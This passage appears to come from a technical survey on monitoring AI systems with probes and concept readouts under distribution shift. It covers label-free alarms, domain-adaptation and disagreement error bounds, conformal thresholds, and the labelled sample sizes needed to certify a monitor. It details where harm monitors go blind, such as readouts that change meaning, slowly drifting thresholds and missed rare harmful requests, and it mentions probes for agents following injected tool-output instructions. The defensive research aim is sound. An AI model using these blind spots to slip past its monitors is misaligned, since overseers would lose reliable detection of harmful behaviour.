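The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the expression is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Weighting by the covariance of the test data makes sense because it measures how closely the probes' scores agree on those data. Two probes can have very different weights and still agree if their weights differ only in directions along which the data hardly vary.

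Suppose each activation consists of two independent numbers with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Almost all the variation in both scores comes from the first number, which both probes weight equally, so their Mahalanobis similarity is 0.995. Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.92, which wrongly suggests that the scores are nearly opposite.

In the truth and lying experiments, Mahalanobis similarity accounted for 98% of the variation (R²) in AUROC between pairs of domains, while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. In simulations with five kinds of data, Mahalanobis similarity accounted for at least 95.7% of the variation, while cosine similarity accounted for 1.2% to 55.3%.

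Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of this fit to future work, but some of the fit is to be expected. The probe trained on the new domain ranks that domain's cases almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores will usually rank them well too.

The measure also requires a probe fitted on the new domain, which requires labels from that domain. Anyone who has those labels can test the old probe on them directly. Mahalanobis similarity is therefore more useful for explaining why a probe transferred than for predicting whether it will.

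### Alarms that need no labels

Monitors mostly run on unlabelled data, so developers also look for warning signs in the inputs, activations and scores.

Uncertainty is one sign that a readout has changed meaning. Concept predictions become less certain on noisy photos, and MixCEM uses this uncertainty to reduce its side channel. But the soft probabilities that express uncertainty can also leak other information. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) avoid this by running the concept network many times with different units randomly switched off. They convert each prediction to 0 or 1 and average the results, so a concept predicted in 70 of 100 runs gets 0.7.

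On toy data where the concept was useless for predicting the answer, accuracy was still 86% with ordinary soft values because of leakage, but 50% with the averaged votes. On other toy data, where uncertainty about the concept helped predict the answer, accuracy was 95% with the averaged votes and 52% with single yes-or-no values. Lockhart and colleagues didn't test the method under distribution shift, and it can't flag a network that makes the same wrong prediction in every run.

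Another sign is how far an activation lies from the training activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's sparse features with the average features of the class the model predicts. For a vision transformer, this separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.924 across eight collections. On the hardest collection, the AUROC was 0.726, and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 84% of unfamiliar ones. These figures measure how well the method recognizes unfamiliar images, not failed readouts.

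Stacey and colleagues decided how much to trust a probe based on an answer's distance from the training activations. They used Mahalanobis distance, which treats deviations as larger in directions where the training activations vary little. For the closest answers, they averaged the probe's score and the answer probability. The probe's share shrank with distance, reaching zero for any answer farther out than half of the training examples.

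An alarm like this helps only if there is something better than the probe to fall back on. For short answers under the three larger shifts, the alarm led the method to discard the probe, so it scored exactly the same as the answer probability alone. For long answers, where the answer probability is nearly useless, the method lowered Llama's score on familiar data from 0.32 to 0.20.

Some bottleneck models make no prediction when an input looks unfamiliar. *GlanceNets* (2022) combines concept learning with *open-set recognition*, which detects inputs unlike those in training. Withholding predictions on such inputs keeps leaked information from affecting the output, according to *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023). This works only when the detector recognizes the input as unfamiliar.

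### Disagreement among equally good probes

If several readouts fit the training data equally well but disagree on a new input, the training data didn't determine the answer for that input. Under one of Jayabahu's prompts, for example, the frozen and refitted probes ranked the rival trials in nearly opposite orders, which an operator could have noticed without knowing the truth.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn disagreement into an alarm for classifiers in general:

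1. Train a classifier whose last layer gives a distribution over possible weights instead of a single set.
2. On batches of familiar data, sample many alternative predictions and record the highest share of inputs on which any alternative differs from the main classifier.
3. Do the same for each batch of new data, and raise an alarm if the result is higher than in, say, 95% of the familiar batches.

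Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the shift, the alarm detects harmful shifts and is not triggered by harmless ones. In tests on images and medical records, it detected harmful shifts about as well as existing methods and raised few alarms on harmless ones. However, the sampled classifiers mostly agreed with the main one, so the researchers increased disagreement by drawing each predicted class at random according to its probability. The alarm therefore partly measures low confidence and may miss confident mistakes.

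Probes with different weights won't necessarily disagree when one of them is wrong. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten toxicity probes on different samples of 500 examples from the same data. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.25, and the paper presents this as a sign that they are less likely to fail together. But two probes can have low cosine similarity and still give nearly the same scores, and probes trained on the same data may all learn the same correlate of toxicity. If all ten respond to alarming words, for example, they will all wrongly flag a harmless request that contains one.

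### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

None of these alarms detects a change of meaning itself. An input can look familiar even when the concept and its correlate no longer occur together. For example, a harmless request may consist of ordinary words that were common in harmful training examples. A readout can also still work on inputs that look unfamiliar, as it did on the clinical notes in the tests of medical truth probes. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a frozen probe that detects when a model has mixed up which items in its prompt belong together. In all six models, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary was unfamiliar, the distracting text was unfamiliar, or the amount of interfering material changed.

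No alarm that works without labels can avoid this problem without further assumptions. For example, suppose requests for help finding security holes in code start to come more from attackers than from the code's owners. The correct labels change while the text and activations stay the same, so an alarm that uses only the text and activations will not detect the change.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that detecting a shift doesn't reveal its effect on a model. They propose reproducing the observed change on older data with known labels. A developer could do the same for probes. For example, if requests start arriving in a new document format, the developer can put old labelled requests into that format and test the probe on them. The developer needs to know what caused the shift, since the same shift in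 the data can come from different users or from a fault in input processing.

### A practical order of tests

Cheap tests can come first, with new labels reserved for the questions that only they can answer.

1. *Run the baselines.* If a probe clearly beats a word-count classifier and does much better on real labels than on random ones, neither vocabulary nor memorization can fully explain its performance.
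2. *Test contrast sets for each suspected correlate.* A readout that passes isn't relying much on those correlates in that kind of text, though it may rely on others.
3. *Leave out one dataset at a time*, and check the ranking and the threshold separately. Good results rule out dependence on any single dataset, but not on a correlate that all of them share.
4. *Re-score stored examples after every model update.* Benign examples reveal a changed false positive rate, and harmful ones reveal lost recall. Neither can rule out failure on new kinds of input.
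5. *Use unlabelled alarms to choose what to label*, and add a random sample to catch failures that look familiar. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about one, so the developer will also need to search for harmful examples.
6. *Score the frozen probe and a new one on those labels.* If the frozen probe still ranks the cases well at a threshold that works, this rules out a large failure on the kinds of input in the sample. If it doesn't, the new probe's score helps show whether refitting could fix the problem.

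## Bounding the error on new data

Tests can reveal failures on the cases a developer tries, but putting an upper limit on a readout's error across all the new data requires an assumption about how the new data differ from the old. *Error* here means the share of cases the readout gets wrong at a fixed threshold, so it includes mistakes caused by threshold drift as well as by poor ranking.

### When only the mix of inputs changes

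The simplest guarantee assumes that the concept applies to the same inputs as before and that the readout gives each input the same score. Let e(x) be the chance that the readout is wrong on input x, and let p(x) and q(x) be how often x occurs in the old and new data. If no input is more than k times as common as before, then q(x) ≤ k p(x), and

new error = Σ q(x) e(x)

≤ Σ k p(x) e(x) = k × old error.

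For example, a readout with 1% error on the old data has at most 5% error on the new data if k = 5.

The error can reach this bound, because the inputs that become more common may be the ones the readout gets wrong. The readout that detected alarming words was wrong on the 2% of requests that either contained such words but were harmless or lacked them but were harmful. If these requests all become 45 times as common, they make up 90% of the new data. The readout's error is then 90%, which equals the bound of 45 × 2%.

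The bound doesn't apply if the concept's relation to the inputs changes, as when requests about security holes start to come from attackers instead of the code's owners. A model update can also invalidate the bound, because the same request may then get a different score. If the new data contain any input that never occurred before, k is infinite.

Even when the assumptions hold, k is hard to establish. If a group of requests becomes 45 times as common, k must be at least 45, but no list of groups can prove that k is small, since some narrower group may have grown more. With activations, small changes in frequency also multiply. Suppose an activation has 3,584 independent numbers, and the new data make some values of each number 1.01 times as common. An activation with all of those values is then 1.01^3584, or about 3 × 10¹⁵, times as common.

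### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that doesn't use k. It starts from a class of classifiers, such as all linear probes on one layer, and holds for every classifier h in the class:

new error of h ≤ old error of h + ½d + λ.

- The *old error* comes from labelled examples of the old data.
- The *divergence* term, ½d, is the largest change between the old and new data in how often any two classifiers in the class disagree. If two probes disagree on 3% of old cases and 13% of new ones, and no other pair changes more, this term is 0.10.
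- The *joint error*, λ, is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in the class achieves. If the best compromise is wrong on 2% of old cases and 3% of new ones, λ is 0.05.

For a probe with an old error of 0.02, the bound is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.17, so the probe is wrong on at most 17% of the new data.

To see why, let h* be the best compromise. On new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on new data than on old data, and on old data they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. So the error of h on new data is at most its error on old data, plus ½d, plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on old and new data.

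Estimating the divergence from samples adds a further term,

4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m],

where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each side, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and v measures how flexible the class is. For linear probes with an offset, v is one more than the number of entries in an activation. With 3,584 entries and 95% confidence, it takes about 230 million unlabelled examples from each side to bring this term down to 0.1.

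### Where a change of meaning enters the bound

Suppose the new inputs are identical to the old ones, but every label is reversed. Every pair of probes disagrees as often as before, so the divergence is zero. A probe that was wrong on 2% of cases is now wrong on 98%. Every probe's old and new errors add up to 1, so λ = 1 and the bound is 0.02 + 0 + 1 = 1.02, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1.

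Unlabelled data can't reveal the reversal. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled new data to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt an old classifier. They treated λ as negligible in their experiments.

However, a change of meaning doesn't always make λ large. In the example with alarming words, a second readout detected harm with 96% accuracy on both old and new data. If the class includes that readout, λ is at most 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The word and harm readouts disagree on at most 6% of the old data but at least 86% of the new data. The divergence term is therefore at least 0.80, and unlabelled data can reveal the danger in this case.

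Now suppose the developer considers only thresholds on the word readout's score, which makes the divergence much easier to estimate. If half of all requests are harmful both before and after the shift, half also contain alarming words both times, and the divergence is zero. But the word readout's errors add up to 0.02 + 0.90 = 0.92, and a classifier that always gives the same verdict does worse, at 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, so λ is 0.92. With this narrower class, the problem appears only in λ, which the developer can't measure with unlabelled data.

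### Old and new activations are easy to tell apart

With a broad class of probes, the divergence term is often close to its maximum. If a linear classifier distinguishes old activations from new ones with balanced accuracy a, the divergence term is at least 2a − 1. This follows from comparing that classifier with one that always outputs "old". At a balanced accuracy of 95%, the term is at least 0.90, which makes the bound almost useless even if λ is zero. Such accuracy is plausible, since Fomin's linear classifier usually identified which collection a prompt came from.

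Small samples make the problem worse. A linear classifier can split almost any set of 3,585 activations, each with 3,584 entries, into any two groups, so two small samples from the same distribution can appear completely different. Testing the classifier on held-out activations avoids this, but it gives only a lower limit on the divergence, and the bound needs an upper limit. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note that computing an upper limit for linear classifiers is intractable.

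They had the same difficulty with much simpler features, the counts of 1,600 common words and word pairs in product reviews. Random guessing would give an error of ½, but the estimated distance from clothing reviews to book or DVD reviews was by itself well above that. The distance still helped predict which sources would work worse, because classifiers trained on more distant kinds of review made more errors on clothing reviews.

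### A version for bottleneck models

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, adapted this bound to concept embedding models. They call it the first generalization error bound for concept bottleneck models. It limits the error of the final answer on new data by the sum of four terms:

- the old error when the model receives the true concepts,
- half the divergence between the old representations, built from the true concepts, and the new ones,
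- a joint error like λ,
- a constant R times the average error of the predicted concepts on old data.

None of these terms limits how often the concept units are wrong on new data. Estimating the joint error still requires new labels, and the theorem shows only that a finite R exists.

Xu and colleagues used the bound to develop a training method. They trained the representations so that a second network could not easily distinguish old images from new ones, while still allowing some difference. On bird photos with swapped backgrounds, their model correctly classified 92.9% of birds as land birds or water birds, compared with 74.8% for a plain bottleneck. But its concept accuracy was only about one point higher, at 94.6% against 93.6%. A large improvement in classification accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts have improved.

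Making old and new representations look alike also doesn't guarantee a low error on new data. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues give a counterexample in which the representations match and the error on the old data is small, but the classifier fails on the new data. This can happen if old positives and new negatives both map to 1, while old negatives and new positives map to −1. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the two sets of representations are identical, but a classifier that is perfect on the old data gets every new case wrong.

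### Why unlabelled data aren't enough

A better algorithm can't remove the need for assumptions about the labels. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) considered any method that learns from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. A small divergence and a small λ are together enough for learning to succeed, but neither is enough alone, even under covariate shift, where each input keeps the same label probabilities.

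One of their examples places the inputs on a line. The old data occupy the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the new data occupy the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. The classifiers are thresholds, which assign 1 to everything left of a cutoff and 0 to everything right of it. With many closely spaced points, the divergence is tiny, because any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of the old and new data. Covariate shift holds because no point has two different labels. Yet a threshold that fits all the old data misclassifies nearly all the new data.

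The general proof uses two possible worlds with the same old data and the same new inputs, but opposite labels on the new inputs. A learning method receives the same data in both worlds, so its output can't depend on which one it is in. Any classifier's errors in the two worlds add up to 1, so in at least one world the error is ½ or more. Larger samples don't help as long as the new examples are unlabelled.

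The same paper shows that reweighting the old examples to resemble the new ones can help or do harm. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The best threshold is 0.7, predicting 1 below it and 0 above, with 10% error. If the new inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1 and have label 1, this threshold misclassifies them all, while reweighting leads to a threshold that classifies them all correctly. If the new labels are 0 instead, the results are reversed, even though the unlabelled data are the same.

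Ben-David and Urner later found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled.

### Training a critic to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, obtain a more useful bound by assuming that the true labels aren't the worst ones possible. Their method has three steps:

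1. Train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the original classifier on old data and disagree with it on new data.
2. Subtract the rate of disagreement on old data from the rate on new data.
3. Add the result to the original classifier's old error, along with a margin for sampling.

If the critic's answers were the true labels, the difference in step 2 would equal the rise in error. The method therefore assumes that the real rise is no larger than this difference. Suppose a readout has 2% error on old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of old cases and 16% of new ones. Before allowing for sampling error, the bound is 2% + (16% − 1%) = 17%. With 5,000 old cases, 5,000 new cases and 99% confidence, the sampling margin is 4.8 points, which raises the bound to about 22%.

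Rosenfeld and Garg tested this on 11 image collections with many kinds of shift. The table covers networks that weren't trained to make old and new data look alike. The last row shows the most accurate earlier method they compared, which estimates the error without trying to bound it.

| Method | Average gap between predicted and true error | Shifts where the true error was within the prediction |
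| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic uses all the network's features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic uses only the output scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| Output scores, without the sampling margin | 8.3 points | 75.6% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30.0% |

The bound that used output scores was almost always valid, but typically overstated the error by about 15 points. It held in only 75% of cases for networks trained to make old and new data look alike. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because such training also makes it harder for a critic to disagree with the network only on new data.

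Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tighten the bound by discouraging the critic from disagreeing on new inputs that resemble old ones. This requires assuming that the original classifier does no worse on those inputs than before, which fails if those inputs have new labels. They also show that the bound must include λ again if the labelling rule differs between the old and new data.

No published work appears to compute a divergence or disagreement bound for a language-model probe. Choosing a critic would be difficult. A two-class probe has only one output score, and in the alarming-words example, a critic limited to that score would find no rise in disagreement. The bound would then be 2% before the sampling margin, while the true error was 90%.

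A critic that uses the whole activation has the opposite problem. Suppose every new activation is shifted along a direction in which the old ones don't vary. The critic can put a large weight on that direction and classify every new request as harmful without changing its outputs on old requests. If the probe flags only 5% of the new requests, the critic disagrees with it on the other 95%, so the bound is nearly useless however accurate the probe is.

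### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) gives a version that limits false alarms. Suppose a developer has scores for 199 benign prompts and wants a false positive rate of at most 5%. The developer sets the threshold at the 190th lowest score, and any higher score triggers an alarm. If the next benign prompt comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks when ranked with the other 199. Only the top 10 ranks trigger an alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10/200, or 5%.

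This works for any scoring method, however poor, as long as the developer chooses it before looking at the 199 scores. The old and new scores must also be *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Distribution shift usually breaks this condition.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction*, apply the same idea to bottleneck concepts. Instead of one list of concepts for an image, their method gives a collection of possible lists, which contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This guarantee also requires exchangeability. (A related method in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) covers only the final class, not the concepts.)

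*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) credits Tibshirani and others (2019) with extending conformal prediction to covariate shift. The usual approach weights each labelled example by the ratio of its input's new frequency to its old frequency. If prompts containing code rise from 10% to 50% of traffic and nothing else changes, each code prompt gets a weight of 5 and every other prompt gets a weight of 5/9. This restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. The method therefore needs the same density ratios as the k-fold bound, and it can't cover a change in what counts as harmful.

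The guarantee also covers only the average error. An overall false positive rate of 5% can include a rate of 100% on one twentieth of benign traffic. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* addresses this by controlling the average error over user-defined groups, which protects rare groups better.

Other methods keep adjusting the threshold so that the share of cases that trigger an alarm stays near a target. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) explains that this controls the false alarm rate under any shift, even an adversarial one, but also hides slow failures. For example, if a probe's scores for harmful requests gradually fall to the level of its scores for benign ones, the threshold adjusts and the alarm rate stays on target, even though the alarms no longer distinguish harmful requests from benign ones.

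### What a labelled sample buys

Labeling random cases from the new data removes the need for most of these assumptions. If a readout's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors on n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So if a readout gets 300 random cases right, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%.

More generally, showing that an error rate is below p with 95% confidence takes at least log 0.05 / log(1 − p) cases with no errors:

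| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The cases must be drawn independently and at random, and must not have been used to develop the readout. If the developer adjusts the threshold until the readout gets all 300 right, the calculation no longer applies.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses the same formula to set thresholds for probes that monitor AI agents. Its requirement is stricter than the conformal one, which limits only the average false positive rate. With 19 benign cases, the conformal threshold for a 5% rate is the highest of the 19 scores. The rate then averages 5% across the samples a developer might draw, but it exceeds 10% in about one sample in seven. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the developer needs at least 59 cases. One of the four tests had only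 23 independent benign cases, too few to certify even a 10% rate, so Gao set no threshold for it.

In another test, probes predicted whether an agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. Gao used 100 benign cases to set a threshold, with 95% confidence that at most 10% of such cases would trigger a false alarm. On new tasks, 18.7% of benign cases triggered one. If these cases had come from the same distribution as the original 100, a rate this high would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time.

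The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per task. Each case in that test consisted of up to ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the case. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is about 40%. A developer who certifies the rate per attempt may greatly underestimate how many tasks the monitor will interrupt.

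Bounding the share of harmful requests that a monitor misses is harder. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no harmful requests. A monitor that never flags anything would make no errors on such a sample. It misses every harmful request, even though its overall error is below 1%.

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of harmful requests, a developer needs a random sample of 59 harmful requests, all of which the monitor catches. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, finding 59 takes about 59,000 labelled random requests. Showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1% takes about 299,000. Labelling only the requests that the monitor flags would be less work, but that sample would contain none of the harmful requests it missed.

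A developer can use a smaller sample by drawing high-scoring requests more heavily and correcting for the known sampling rates. This helps least when the readout has changed meaning, because the harmful requests may then be spread among the low scores. Experts could also write harmful requests, but the resulting limit would apply to requests like theirs, which may differ from those real attackers send.
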